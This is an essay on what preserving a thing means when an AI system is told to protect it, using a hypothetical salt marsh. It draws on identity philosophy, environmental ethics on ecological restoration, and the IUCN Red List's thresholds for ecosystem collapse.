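# What Counts as Preserving Something When an AI Is Told to Protect It

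## What the instruction "protect this" leaves open

To preserve something is to keep it in existence, usually against decay, damage or neglect. People preserve forests, species, buildings, languages and institutions, all of which keep changing. Seedlings replace dead trees, masons replace stones, and speakers coin words. A steward, meaning whoever has the job of protecting such a thing, therefore needs to know which changes it can go through and still be the same thing. Philosophers have debated this question, which they call identity over time, since antiquity. It becomes a practical question when the steward is an AI system that acts with some independence on a short written instruction.

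Suppose a coastal authority tells an AI system to "protect this salt marsh." A salt marsh is a low stretch of mud and salt-tolerant plants that the tide floods and drains. The system has money, machinery and contractors, but no other guidance. Here are three possible outcomes after forty years.

In one case, a port company wanted the site, so the steward let it dig up the marsh and built a new one twenty kilometres up the coast, with the same area, pattern of creeks and mix of plants. In another, the steward walled off the marsh with sluice gates and has kept the water, mud and plants exactly as they were on the day of the order, so no tide comes in and the creeks never shift. In a third, the sea warmed, and each time a species weakened, the steward replaced it with a hardier one from elsewhere. The site is still green and tidal, but none of the original species remains.

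Each of these fits the wording. Someone who rejects all three outcomes does so for a different reason each time, even though a competent system may know that no sensible official would accept the rebuilt marsh. The rebuilt marsh is a different marsh in a different place, the walled marsh no longer does what marshes do, and in the restocked marsh nothing that used to live there is left. If any one of these objections became the steward's only rule, that rule would permit at least one of the other outcomes. For instance, a rule that the marsh must stay where it is would permit the wall.

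### Sameness, copies and kinds

Part of the trouble is that "same" has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005, revised 2026) distinguishes qualitative from numerical identity. Things are qualitatively identical if they resemble each other exactly, as two coins from one mould may, and numerically identical if they are really one thing. In ordinary change, a thing keeps its numerical identity but not its qualitative identity, as when a cold pan becomes hot. The rebuilt marsh could show the reverse, since it might match the old marsh in every visible respect and still be a second marsh.

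The English philosopher John Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding*, gave a simple reason for counting the new marsh as a second one. Things that exist in different places at the same moment are different things, however alike they are. If the new marsh was complete before the diggers reached the old one, then for a while there were two marshes, and most philosophers are reluctant to accept that two things can later be one and the same.

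An identity condition states what must hold for a thing at a later time to be the same thing as at an earlier time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* gives the general form: x at time t is the same F as y at time t′ if and only if some relation holds between them. For persons, one candidate for the relation is psychological continuity. Mathematicians have a complete condition for sets, which are the same if and only if they have the same members. No such condition exists for marshes, so a steward cannot simply look one up, and there may be none for any physical object. The philosopher Peter Strawson once proposed using the term "criterion of identity" only where someone could state a necessary and sufficient condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals*, that can work for numbers and sets but probably not for concrete things, and Strawson withdrew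 the proposal in 1997.

The steward first has to know what sort of object the order is about. A cathedral is a particular, a single thing with one location at a time. A text is a type, which can have many copies, or tokens. The philosopher David Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, uses the example of *War and Peace*. The sentence "*War and Peace* has been printed thousands of times" is true, but no single copy has been printed thousands of times, so the sentence must be about something other than a copy. A fire in one bookshop does not harm the novel, whereas a fire at Chartres could destroy the cathedral itself.

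Everyday speech doesn't always distinguish the two. Two people who took "the same bus" may have sat in one vehicle or used the same route at different hours. The word "this" in the order about the marsh refers to a particular. But if the authority issued the order because a regulation requires a certain number of hectares of salt marsh on that coast, it wanted a quantity of a type, and the rebuilt marsh is a success. Mistaking an order about a particular for one about a type can do serious damage. A librarian's system that took "protect *War and Peace*" to be about the text could scan Tolstoy's manuscript and then pulp it.

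When the order does concern a particular thing, the changes that thing can survive depend on what kind of thing it is. A kitten that grows up is no longer a kitten, but it is still the same cat. The cat can even survive having all its matter replaced, as long as it stays alive. But if someone tears down a garage and builds a treehouse from the boards, the garage is gone, because a building needs more than its matter to survive. Philosophers use the term "sortals" for nouns that carry this sort of information. Some, like "kitten", name a phase, while others, on the usual view, name a kind that a thing cannot leave without ceasing to exist.

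Suppose the marsh silts up and becomes dry pasture. If "salt marsh" is a permanent kind, like "cat", the thing the authority wanted to protect no longer exists. If it is a phase, like "kitten", then something longer-lived, perhaps a piece of coast, used to be a marsh and is now in another phase. Philosophers disagree about whether permanent kinds can be as specific as "river" or only as general as "geographic feature". Justin Mooney doubts that there are any. In a 2023 article whose abstract appears in PhilArchive's list of papers, *Results for 'Criteria of Identity'*, Mooney defends a criterion of identity suited to the view that the supposed permanent kinds are phases too. If that view is right, keeping the thing in existence might be rather easy, since it could survive as pasture. The authority would have to ask that it go on existing as a salt marsh.

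### The Ship of Theseus

The best-known puzzle in this area began as a preservation project. The Greek biographer Plutarch writes in *Life of Theseus*, 23, that the Athenians kept the thirty-oared galley that had brought their legendary king Theseus and the city's youths safely home. They preserved it until the time of Demetrius Phalereus, who ran Athens from 317 to 307 BC, and from time to time replaced old timbers with sound new ones. The ship became the philosophers' stock example in disputes about growth, with some arguing that it remained the same ship and others that it did not.

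The argument that it is still the same ship starts from the premise that replacing one plank does not destroy a ship. Each repair therefore leaves the Athenians with the same ship they had before it. Identity is transitive, which means that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. So after the last repair the Athenians still have Theseus's ship, even though none of its original planks remain.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes added a second ship in *The Ship of Theseus*, a passage from his *Elements of Philosophy* (1655). Suppose someone had kept the old planks as they were removed and later reassembled them in the same order. That ship would have all the original timber in its original arrangement, and it is hard to deny that it, too, is the ship Theseus sailed. An owner who has a boat taken apart for transport and then reassembled does not usually think it is a new boat.

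Philosophers call the repaired ship Replacement and the one built from the old planks Reassembly. If the original ship is both Replacement and Reassembly, then Replacement is Reassembly, by the same transitivity that the first argument relied on. But they are two ships, since one could sink while the other stayed afloat. So we have to give up at least one of the claims, although each seemed sound before there was a second ship. Gradual replacement keeps an unbroken history and a working ship, reassembly keeps the material, and the Athenians had never had to say which of these they were preserving.

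There are several ways out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on identity over time sets out what each one costs.

- A ship is never identical with its planks; the planks only constitute it, as clay constitutes a statue. Replacement can then be the original, and Reassembly merely consists of what the original used to consist of. The price is that wherever there is a ship there is also a second object, the planks, in the same place.
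- "Same" is incomplete until someone adds a noun. Replacement and the original are one and the same ship, while Reassembly and the original are one and the same collection of planks. Critics object that this conflicts with Leibniz's Law, the principle that if a and b are identical, whatever is true of a is true of b.
- Roderick Chisholm argued that, strictly speaking, nothing survives the loss of a part. Replacement is the original only in a "loose and popular" sense.
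- Others treat objects as stretched out in time as well as in space. The whole affair is then one Y-shaped object that contains a great many ships, among them the stem together with either branch.

None of these accounts is much use to a steward as it stands. The first gives a definite answer only to someone who already believes that ships persist through repair. The last implies that there are several ships, and the speaker still has to decide which one "Theseus's ship" refers to.

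Hobbes changed his mind about what makes a ship the same ship. Adriaenssen and Alma (2021), in *Thomas Hobbes and Thomas White on Identity and Discontinuous Existence*, compare the passage of 1655 with an earlier manuscript that Hobbes wrote against his friend White, who had argued that nothing can go out of existence and come back. In the manuscript, a ship lasts as long as it can sail. If it loses an essential part such as the rudder, what remains is not a ship, and fitting a new rudder produces a different ship of the same kind. Yet Hobbes also wrote there that a ship taken apart and rebuilt from the same planks and nails is numerically the same ship. Adriaenssen and Alma point out that only the claim about the missing part requires continuity. Sailors could also get round the sailing test by renewing the rudder bit by bit, so that the ship could always sail. By 1655 Hobbes had settled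 on matter as the test, so that a ship with none of its old planks is a different ship and a ship with some of them is partly the same.

Hobbes's more useful remark is that whether something is still the same depends on what we call it. A body is the same as long as its matter is the same. A river is the same as long as it flows from one source, whatever water runs in it, and a city is the same as long as its acts proceed from the same institution, whoever lives there. Whether the wall preserves the marsh therefore depends on whether a marsh is more like a ship or a river. If it is like the ship Hobbes described in 1655, matter in a certain shape, the wall preserves it better than anything else could. If it is like a river, the marsh ended the day the wall stopped the tide, even though every plant was still in place.

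The other two outcomes match the ships less closely. The steward restocked the marsh piece by piece, much as the Athenians repaired their ship, but used different species where the Athenians had replaced timber with timber. The argument from small steps therefore has to cover a change in design as well as in material. The rebuilt marsh would be a case of reassembly only if the steward had moved the old mud and plants up the coast. It is a replica, because it was made with nursery stock on fresh mud and has neither the old material nor an unbroken history.

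Gareth Evans and Nathan Salmon have a well-known argument that counts against a steward settling for Hobbes's "partly the same", though that answer sounds like common sense. Suppose it is indeterminate whether the restocked marsh is the old marsh. The old marsh is determinately the old marsh, so it has a property that the restocked one lacks. By Leibniz's Law they are then two things, and the matter was not indeterminate after all. Defenders of vague identity dispute the last step. Even if the argument works, words can still be vague. "The marsh" might refer to a strip of land, a community of plants or a tidal system, and the question could have a plain answer for each of them. The authority can remove that vagueness by writing a longer order.

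### Whether the thing exists and whether its value does

Even if the authority settled which outcomes still contain the old marsh, it would not yet know whether its order had succeeded. A thing can still exist after losing what was valuable about it, and what was valuable can also remain after the thing itself is gone.

The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Enhancing nature's contributions to people*, a survey of AI in this field, sorts the benefits of ecosystems to people into four groups: regulating (such as clean drinking water), provisioning (food and fibre), cultural (recreation, beauty, spiritual value) and supporting (such as soil renewal). If the authority wanted the marsh for clean water and fish, the rebuilt marsh may supply as much of both, in which case the end of the old one takes away neither benefit. The walled marsh may well be numerically the same marsh as the old one but supply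 very little, because the fish cannot get in. Cultural benefits are harder to move. A village that has held a festival on that shore for generations may get nothing from an equally good shore twenty kilometres away, and people who value this marsh simply because it already exists will accept no substitute.

People often mix the two questions when they complain that a place "isn't the same any more". They may mean that the old place is gone, in which case improving the new one won't bring it back, or only that it has got worse, in which case repairs might help. A steward has to check both identity and benefits, because a good substitute would pass a check of benefits alone and a ruin would pass a check of identity alone.

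### What AI systems do in conservation now

The marsh steward has more authority than the systems now in use. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's survey, which draws on work up to 2025, describes tools that monitor, predict and advise. A model with only general training on sound and text recognises groups of animals such as birds and frogs from recordings about as well as systems built for the task. Indigenous groups in the Brazilian Amazon use drones and AI-based monitoring to detect illegal miners on their land.

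Prediction covers larger areas and longer periods. One classifier estimated extinction risk for species that conservationists had too little data to assess. Neural networks have mapped plant diversity across Australia from vegetation plots, climate and human impact. The planning example closest to the marsh is a study of Kolkata's wetlands, where an AI analysis found that 60% of the benefits the wetlands provide were under threat. Planners can use that result to choose where to build and what to conserve.

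In these examples, people decide what should happen to a site and do the work. The Stockholm Resilience Centre also warns that AI-generated findings are not enough on their own for sound decisions. Only about half of the models that predict such benefits include an estimate of their uncertainty. The research concentrates on richer countries, and many of the places with the most species get less attention. Some proposals go further than current practice. *The ethical implications of using artificial intelligence to manipulate or enhance natural ecosystems* (Ukpaka, 2024) discusses using sensors and actuators to regulate an ecosystem's temperature or nutrient levels, and using AI to help edit the genes of plants and animals. It lists loss of authenticity among the objections.

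A system that moves mud, plants and water on its own authority is therefore still hypothetical, but the tools it would rely on are already in use, and they detect a site's features. For example, a program that labels aerial images by vegetation would give the rebuilt marsh the same label as the old one.

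## Origin: can a restored place be the original?

A vegetation label doesn't show whether the tide or contractors made a marsh. Philosophers have argued since the early 1980s about whether that difference in origin matters, starting with the case of a beach.

### The mined dunes

Robert Elliot, in *Faking Nature* (1982), describes a company that wants to mine beach sand for rutile, a titanium ore. The mining will strip the vegetation and destroy the dunes. Everyone involved agrees that the dunes are valuable for more than their usefulness, and the company promises to put them back as they were afterwards. It regards any loss as temporary. The promise rests on what Elliot calls the "restoration thesis", the claim that creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying what was there.

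He had in mind a real dispute over sand-mining on Fraser Island. Australia's deputy prime minister, Doug Anthony, had suggested that mining could resume once the public knew more about how companies were reclaiming the land. The commissioners of an official inquiry disagreed. They doubted that the plants would recover, and held that even if they did, mining would permanently destroy the impression of a wild, uncultivated island.

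Elliot thinks that restorers seldom deliver what they promise, and he advises campaigners to say so, because that argument persuades people with very different values. For his own argument, though, he supposes that the restoration succeeds so well that even a close inspection reveals no trace of the mine. An engineer might then argue that if the old dunes and the new ones are exactly alike, they must be equally valuable. Elliot replies that this assumes the point in dispute, which is whether only a thing's present features can affect its value.

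His counterexamples come mostly from art. A council wants to lay sewer pipes where a sculpture stands in someone's garden. The sculpture is too fragile to move, so the engineer offers a replica that the best experts could not tell from the original. The owner might prefer the replica to nothing but would hardly call it full compensation. Someone who expects a Vermeer for a birthday is disappointed to get an exact copy of a lost one. Someone who treasures a delicate carving learns that it was made from the bone of a person killed for the purpose. The carving looks the same, but its owner no longer values it in the same way.

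So the way a thing came about can affect its value. Elliot adds that part of what people value in wild land is that it came about without them. He uses "natural" to mean roughly "unmodified by human activity", which is a matter of degree. The restored dunes exist because a company built them, so they lack something the old dunes had. Elliot does not think everything natural is good, since disease is natural, and he allows that turning a barren landscape into a rich one may improve it.

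The examples support the first step better than the second. The carving shows that a terrible origin can spoil something's value, but not that an origin free of human influence adds any. A dune, unlike a Vermeer, also has no artist whose intentions a copy would fail to express. Elliot accepts that nature is not a work of art, and answers with a story about a stand of straight, evenly spaced mountain ash that he had long admired. When he learned that people had planted it to replace a burnt forest, he saw it differently and valued it less. Many people would react the same way, but someone who still admired the trees as much would not obviously be making a mistake, and the story gives that person no reason to value them less.

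If Elliot is right, people can lose something without noticing. For example, someone might secretly swap an owner's Vermeer for a perfect copy. Elliot also imagines John, who loves wilderness. In one version, a machine gives John the experience of hiking through it. In another, his captors take off his blindfold in a forest of plastic trees. In the last, he walks through a real forest that restorers planted on an old strip mine, and he believes it is ancient. This forest is worth far more than the plastic one, but Elliot thinks John still has less than he wanted. Only a record of the site's past could reveal the loss, because an inspection of the forest would find nothing wrong.

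Some critics reply that no wilderness is left, because the land we call wilderness survives only inside parks that people have fenced and policed. Elliot answers that a boundary does not break the land's continuity with its past. A steward that kept the miners out would preserve that continuity, whereas one that let them in and then rebuilt the dunes perfectly would not.

Basl, in *Restitutive Restoration*, reads the conclusion as the fairly modest claim that a perfect replica is worth less than the original if all else is equal. But all else may not be equal. Suppose a species that lives on the site was common before the mine opened and is rare by the time the restoration is finished. The restored site could then be worth more than the original was, even without a natural origin.

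### Restored places as artefacts

For Elliot, the forest on the strip mine is a real forest with the wrong history. The American philosopher Eric Katz went further in his 1992 essay "The Big Lie", and he restates the argument in *Anne Frank's Tree* (2015). Katz argues that an artefact such as a chair exists because somebody designed it for a purpose, whereas a forest that grew by itself has no purpose, and much of its value lies in its freedom from human control. In his view, a restored forest is an artefact, or at best a hybrid with natural things in it, because somebody planned it. It cannot have the value of a free thing because human control produced it, and calling it restored nature is the lie in the essay's title.

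Katz also objects to restoration on moral grounds. He thinks it continues the human project of dominating nature, and that people who believe in it have less reason to leave places alone. But he does not oppose every clean-up. The lecture notes *Eric Katz, "The Big Lie"* quote the ending of his 1992 essay, where he wrote that Exxon should try to restore the Alaskan land and waterways it had harmed. He called this "making the best of a bad situation".

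The argument is most plausible when contractors build a whole landscape from bare ground, and less plausible when people change less. Katz counts picking up litter in a meadow as a mild form of restoration, and he says that all restorations involve human intention and design. Yet hardly anyone would say that volunteers who picked up litter had turned the meadow into an artefact.

His test for what counts as an artefact avoids this result. According to notes on his 2012 paper *Further Adventures in the Case against Restoration*, he adopts three conditions from the philosopher Helena Siipi. People make something an artefact only if they modify it on purpose, bring it into existence by doing so, and give it a new function. Planting one sunflower in a field doesn't meet these conditions. Neither does cleaning a polluted stream, because the stream already existed and its function doesn't change.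 These verdicts are sensible, but they concede a lot, because much restoration is more like cleaning a stream than making a chair.

Katz ranks the cases in between by how natural they are. He says a fence that catches blowing sand makes a more natural dune than a bulldozer does. He considers wolves that wander into the United States from Canada wild, and wolves that people trap in Canada and release a little less so. Captive-bred wolves rank lower, and cloned wolves rank lowest, raising some of the same questions as revived extinct animals. Yeuk-Sze Lo, one of his critics, points out that nobody calls a heart patient an artefact because she has a pacemaker. Katz replies that the patient is partly an artefact, but that the example doesn't matter because humans are different from nature.

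Another critic, Richard Sylvan, argued that human influence fades, as when a gardener abandons a plot cleared from a forest and the forest grows back. Katz replies that the returning plants will not be the ones that would have grown there without the garden. That is true, but a lightning fire also changes which trees grow afterwards, and nobody calls the new forest unnatural. Katz admits that we might not want to call the overgrown garden an artefact, and says only that it is not equivalent to undisturbed nature.

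Once he accepts a scale, his argument shows only that restored places are artificial to some degree, not that they are a different kind of thing. For light repairs, the degree may be close to zero. The charge of domination weakens in the same way. Ladkin (2005) argues that restorers can avoid dominating a place if they work alongside nature, aim at the health of the land, keep learning from it and take account of what it already tends to do. King (2019), in *On the Ethical Significance of Ecological Restoration*, also describes restoration as collaboration. A steward that reopened a blocked creek and let the marsh plants return would meet Ladkin's conditions fairly easily, but one that chose and placed every plant would struggle to.

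### Excuses and repairs

The company argues that it should be allowed to damage the dunes because it will restore them. Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, calls such restorations malicious. He calls a restoration benevolent if it repairs past human harm and nobody uses it to justify that harm. The terms describe how people use a restoration, so well-meaning people can still carry out a malicious one.

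In *Contrefaire l'art ou contrefaire la nature* (2009), Light compares benevolent restoration to the repair of a damaged painting, because he thinks forgery is the wrong comparison. If a road accident damaged the middle panel of a great three-panel painting on its way to an exhibition, and a skilled restorer mended it, nobody would say that the museum now had two thirds of a painting and a fake. Similarly, Light argues that if a restored strip of land connects two wilderness areas and lets endangered animals pass between them, it has natural value of its own as part of the larger whole.

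The philosopher Mark Sagoff distinguished purist restorers, who clean a work and put its own pieces back, from integral restorers, who add new pieces. After a man attacked Michelangelo's *Pietà* with a hammer in 1972, the Vatican filled the gaps using an old cast, and Sagoff held that the result was no longer fully Michelangelo's work. Light agrees, and because most ecological restoration also adds new material, he has to concede that most restored places do not have the full value of the original. Some methods are closer to purist restoration, such as stimulating microbes already in the soil to clean the land, or removing introduced plants so that native ones can spread back.

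A difference in motive between malicious and benevolent restoration does not by itself show that the results differ in value. Two planted forests might match tree for tree, even though a logging company planted one to excuse its logging and volunteers planted the other after a fire. Light replies that how a thing is made affects its value, as Elliot himself insists about art, and that the motive is part of how it is made. That is a good reason to judge the two projects differently, but it is harder to see why it would make the volunteers' forest better.

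C. Larrère, who wrote the French summary printed with Light's article, objects that a painting stands still while nature keeps changing, and suggests that a restorer is more like a therapist. This comparison is more useful for questions of identity, because a patient who recovers is the same person who fell ill, whatever the doctors did. Similarly, a damaged marsh can still be the original after someone cleans it, lets the tide back in and replants a few banks, because enough of it survived to treat. If a port company digs up the whole marsh and builds another one elsewhere, nothing of the original is left to treat.

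The dunes are a harder case, because the company puts most of the sand back in the same place. They resemble the ship that Hobbes imagined someone rebuilding from its old planks, except that the grains of sand do not go back in their old order. Someone who thinks that the dunes have returned can still agree with Elliot that they lost value in the process. The sculpture's owner, by contrast, is left with a different object, and might refuse the replica simply because it isn't the sculpture, without having any view about whether origins matter.

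### A reason to keep what already exists

G. A. Cohen turned that thought into a general principle. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping a valuable thing even when something of greater value could replace it. This conservatism has little to do with political parties, and Cohen was a socialist. He describes two ways a person can value a thing for more than the amount or type of value in it: as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to that person. A village that has always held its festival beside a marsh can value the marsh in both ways, and a steward with no history there can still value it in the first way.

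Cohen's argument relies on the example of a statue, in a passage that Nebel (2021) quotes in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*. Suppose an owner happily destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to produce a slightly better one. Cohen thinks the owner has treated the first statue as a mere vessel for beauty, to be replaced as soon as something more beautiful is available. Someone who really valued the statue would have a reason to regret its destruction that the new statue did not cancel. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains the essay, describes the bias toward existing valuable things as not absolute, so a large enough gain can outweigh it.

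None of this depends on where the statue came from. Light had asked what, on Elliot's view, would stop anyone from tearing down the planted mountain ash and replanting it, since it has no natural origin to lose. Cohen's principle gives a reason to leave the trees standing, because they are valuable and already there.

The main objection is that people who want to maximise value can agree with Cohen about the statue. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that they can count historical significance as a source of value. If the old statue is worth 100 for its beauty and 20 for its history, and a new one would be worth 105, maximisers will keep the old one without needing a special principle about existing things.

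The reply is that preserving a value is different from promoting it. Someone who promotes historical value would give up an old statue whenever doing so produced more historical value elsewhere, while someone who preserves it would still have a reason to keep the statue. Sass allows that many people share this intuition. But so far the view has little more than intuition to support it, and people who don't share the intuition are not being inconsistent.

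Nebel objects to Cohen on other grounds, arguing that we do not have a reason to make every valuable thing last. A sandcastle is lovely and ought to wash away, and nobody tries to preserve a pleasant sensation when they could have a more pleasant one. A bias towards whatever exists also has odd results once a replacement is in place. If scholars had a fake of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, the bias would give them a reason to keep the fake but none to recover the real book.

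Nebel proposes that if a thing is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when and because its continued existence is good for it. Dumping radioactive waste in an ecosystem is bad for it, and bulldozing it is worse. Creating a new ecosystem somewhere else doesn't benefit the one that was bulldozed. This explains both the regret and the sandcastle, but only for readers who believe that things can go well or badly for a marsh, and Nebel accepts that reasonable people disagree about that. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, avoids the difficulty by appealing to the pain people feel when they lose things they are attached to. On that account, a marsh that nobody visits or cares about would get no protection.

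### Trading one wetland for another

Under a policy of "no net loss", a developer may fill in a wetland if the developer creates or restores one somewhere else. In Light's terms, every such restoration is malicious because its purpose is to justify the damage. A practical objection is that wetland restoration often fails badly and the results usually don't work like the originals, according to lecture notes on Elliot's article (*Robert Elliot, "Faking Nature"*), which give no figures.

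Suppose the developer wants a 30-hectare marsh. An assessor gives it ten points per hectare, 300 in total, for holding floodwater and feeding fish and birds. The other marshes on the coast have 700 points between them. The developer offers to build 33 hectares of equally good marsh on farmland, which would raise the coast's total from 1,000 points to 1,030. A steward told to maximise the total value of wetlands approves.

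The practical objection lowers the expected value of the new marsh. If the marsh has a one-in-five chance of failing completely, that value is only 264 points, and the steward refuses. The developer then offers 40 hectares, worth 320 after the same discount, and the steward approves. Elliot's objection can also be given a value. If natural origin is worth another 60 points, the old marsh is worth 360, and the steward refuses until the developer offers 46 hectares, worth 368. Both objections make the steward require more new marsh, but it will still give up the old one if the offer is large enough.

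A steward assigned to protect this marsh turns down all three offers. It can agree that the figures are right and that the coast as a whole would score higher, because its task is to protect this marsh, not to raise the coast's total. Cohen's argument explains why an authority might sensibly assign that task. Since the bias is not absolute, refusal could still be wrong in an extreme case, such as when filling the marsh is the only way to save a town from flooding, but a few extra hectares of marsh are not enough to override it.

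Light's painting doesn't support the developer, who might argue that the coast is the real work and each marsh is one panel. Light's restorer repaired a damaged panel, whereas the developer would throw away a sound one and paint another. The difference is clearer when the replacement is repeated. If ten marshes have 100 points each and developers replace them one by one with marshes that have 105, the coast ends up with 1,050 points and none of its original marshes, and the maximising steward has approved every step. Basl gives a similar example, in which a man takes his neighbour's car every month without asking and always returns it clean, with the petrol paid for. Although he compensates her each time, he still owes it to her to stop taking the car without asking.

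A maximiser cannot always imitate the protective steward by giving the old marsh more points for its origin. In one case, a river is about to break its bank. If it does, the old marsh will dry out and the river will form a new one of 31 hectares, without human design. Both marshes get the 60 points for natural origin, so the new one scores 370 to the old one's 360, and the maximiser lets the river through.

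The protective steward has a reason to shore up the bank. On Elliot's view, this would not turn the marsh into an artefact, since he accepts protection even against natural threats and gives the example of the starfish that damage the Great Barrier Reef. But if marshes normally come and go as rivers move, shoring up the bank may be a misguided attempt to make something naturally temporary last.

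## Defining features: when an ecosystem has become a different one

When a river moves away from a marsh, the marsh dries out over years or decades. Grass replaces the sedges, shrubs grow up through the grass, and there is no clear day on which the marsh ends. Origin doesn't distinguish the marsh from the scrub that replaces it, because both formed naturally. A steward that has to report whether the marsh still exists needs to know which features the marsh cannot lose without becoming a different ecosystem.

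### Where one ecosystem stops

The English botanist Arthur Tansley introduced the term "ecosystem" in 1935 for a community of organisms together with its physical surroundings. Later definitions explicitly include their interactions and the space where these happen. Each part of the definition leaves room for choice when applied to a salt marsh. The edge could be the highest tide line, but the marsh also depends on mud that a river carries from hills fifty kilometres away. Geese that feed there for six weeks each winter could count as members or as visitors. An ecologist could require that the species depend on one another, or only that they live in the same place.

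Unlike an animal, an ecosystem has no skin to mark its edge. Kolasa (2014) argues in *Ecological boundaries* that people have to define an ecosystem before they can find its boundary. Ecologists have disagreed about the definitions for a century. According to *The Legend of Order and Chaos* (2011), plant ecologists in the early twentieth century struggled over how to define their basic units and then over whether those units were legitimate. In a 1986 passage that Newman quotes in *Communities and Ecosystems*, Paul Giller and John Gee suggested that community ecology might be the only science without an agreed definition of what it studies. They suspected that the more specific a definition was, the fewer people used it.

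Kurt Jax, Clive Jones and Steward Pickett offered a way of working without an agreed definition in *The Self-Identity of Ecological Units* (1998). Under their scheme, an ecologist who wants to say that a unit has persisted or disappeared first has to state:

- whether its boundary is a line on the ground or follows from a process, such as the reach of the tide;
- which phenomena count, for example plant cover alone or also the flow of water;
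- how finely to sort the components, for example into named species or broad groups such as grasses;
- how closely the components must be linked to one another.

The marsh that the steward restocked with hardier species still exists if the unit is the tidal ground inside a certain line, covered with salt-tolerant plants, but not if the unit is a set of named species that feed and shelter one another. The scheme doesn't determine which definition to choose, but it stops two people from arguing about whether "the marsh" has survived when they mean different things by it.

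### Collapse on the Red List

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), best known for its Red List of threatened species, adopted a similar standard for ecosystems in 2014. A species is extinct when no individuals are left, but an ecosystem has no equivalent endpoint, because another ecosystem always takes its place. *Guidelines for the application of IUCN Red List of Ecosystems Categories* (Keith, Ferrer-Paris and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines collapse as a "transformation of identity", in which an ecosystem loses its defining features and becomes a different type. Assessors may list an ecosystem as Collapsed only when they are at least 99% sure that this has happened throughout the ecosystem's range.

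That is close to an identity condition, but it applies to types of ecosystem. If one salt marsh turns into pasture while others like it survive, the type has collapsed only locally. A steward protecting one particular marsh can use the test to show that the site is no longer a salt marsh, but the rebuilt marsh up the coast could also pass the test.

The Aral Sea in Central Asia is a clear example of collapse. Until 1960, the rivers flowing into it roughly balanced evaporation, but then farmers took more and more of the water for irrigation. The sea had supported 20 species of freshwater fish, more than 150 species of invertebrates, and reed beds where waterbirds lived. By 2005 the reed beds were gone, the water was ten times as salty, and only 28 aquatic species remained on record. Keith and colleagues place the collapse somewhere between 1976 and 1989, when most of the wildlife disappeared.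 The sea still held water, so someone who defined it by its water alone would have seen only that it was shrinking.

To measure how close an ecosystem is to collapse, assessors need an indicator, a quantity they can measure to judge whether it is intact. For the Aral Sea, the number and abundance of fish species may be the closest to what defined the ecosystem. The sea's volume is a reasonable substitute because it affects how salty the water is. Surface area is less direct, but satellites can measure it easily. Assessors must then choose the value of the indicator at which the ecosystem counts as collapsed. They can base this choice on the conditions that key species tolerate, on places where the ecosystem has already collapsed, and on models.

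### How much the threshold matters

With a threshold in hand, assessors can calculate relative severity, which is how far the ecosystem has moved from its initial state towards collapse. For an indicator that falls as the ecosystem gets worse, the formula is:

relative severity = (initial value − present value) ÷ (initial value − collapse value)

An unchanged ecosystem scores 0%, and one that has reached the threshold scores 100%. If reeds once covered 80% of a marsh and now cover 35%, assessors who think it stops being a reed marsh at 20% divide the 45-point fall by the 60-point fall that would reach the threshold, and get 75%. Others might set the threshold at 5%, because a few reeds are enough for the birds that nest in them, or at 30%, because the reeds stop spreading below that.

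The severity of the decline and how much of the ecosystem it affects then determine the risk category. The table is for declines that affect the whole ecosystem.

| Collapse threshold | Calculation | Relative severity | Category if the decline began in 1750 | Category if it took place in the past 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% reed cover | 45 ÷ 75 | 60% | Vulnerable | Endangered |
| 20% reed cover | 45 ÷ 60 | 75% | Endangered | Endangered |
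| 30% reed cover | 45 ÷ 50 | 90% | Critically Endangered | Critically Endangered |

The reeds are the same in every row, but over the longer period, changing the threshold alone can put the marsh in any of the three threatened categories, and with a threshold of 40% it would already have collapsed. The initial value matters too, especially if each generation takes the marsh it grew up with as normal. If assessors start from a cover of 60% and keep the 20% threshold, the severity falls from 75% to 62.5%, and the marsh is Vulnerable rather than Endangered over the longer period.

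The boundaries between the categories were also chosen partly for convenience. For declines over the past 50 years, they are 30%, 50% and 80%. Keith and colleagues acknowledge that there is little theoretical basis for choosing the exact figures, and that they were meant to spread ecosystems usefully among the categories.

The choice of threshold does not always change the result, as an assessment of the Gonakier forests shows. These forests, on the floodplain of the Senegal River, depend on its yearly flood. Assessors took the river's highest level each year at four gauges and found that the average fell from 712 centimetres in 1904–1953 to 619 in 1954–2003. Trees had died at extreme rates between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, when the yearly peak was only about 473 centimetres, so the assessors set the threshold at a fifty-year average of 450 to 500 centimetres. The lower figure gives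 a severity of 93 ÷ 262, or 35%, and the higher gives 93 ÷ 212, or 44%. The forest is Vulnerable in both cases. The threshold would have to be about 526 centimetres for the forest to be Endangered.

The fifty-year average is a weaker choice. Forty years at 712 centimetres followed by ten at 473 would average 664, which gives a severity of no more than 23%. That is too low for any threatened category, although ten years at about 473 centimetres killed trees on a large scale. But Keith and colleagues tell assessors to apply every criterion they have data for and use the worst result, so a count of living trees could still reveal the loss.

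The defining feature of the mountain ash forests of south-eastern Australia is their old trees with hollows, where Leadbeater's possum and other animals live. These animals become rare or absent when there is less than one hollow-bearing tree per hectare. Assessors treat that density as a point of collapse, even though a forest of younger trees may still be standing. They tested this threshold and found that they would have to lower it to 0.7 trees per hectare to change the result of their assessment.

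### Whether nature settles the matter

Mark Sagoff doubts that definitions like these describe anything in nature. Donhauser (2016) explains in *Making Ecological Values Make Sense* that ecologists have no accepted criteria for which things count as ecosystems, so it is hard to know what environmental protection is meant to protect, or what would count as a loss. The reed marsh seems to support this, since three groups of assessors could put it in three different categories without making any arithmetic errors.

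Donhauser replies that ecologists agree more than they admit. Whatever their philosophical views, they study networks of organisms that affect one another's chances of surviving and reproducing. A wolf affects a rabbit directly by eating it, and affects a fox indirectly by leaving it fewer rabbits. Such networks exist in much the same way as extended families do. This is a good answer to the worry that there is nothing to protect, but it doesn't tell a steward when one ecosystem has become another. Extended families have no clear boundaries either, and nobody can say exactly when one has become a different family.

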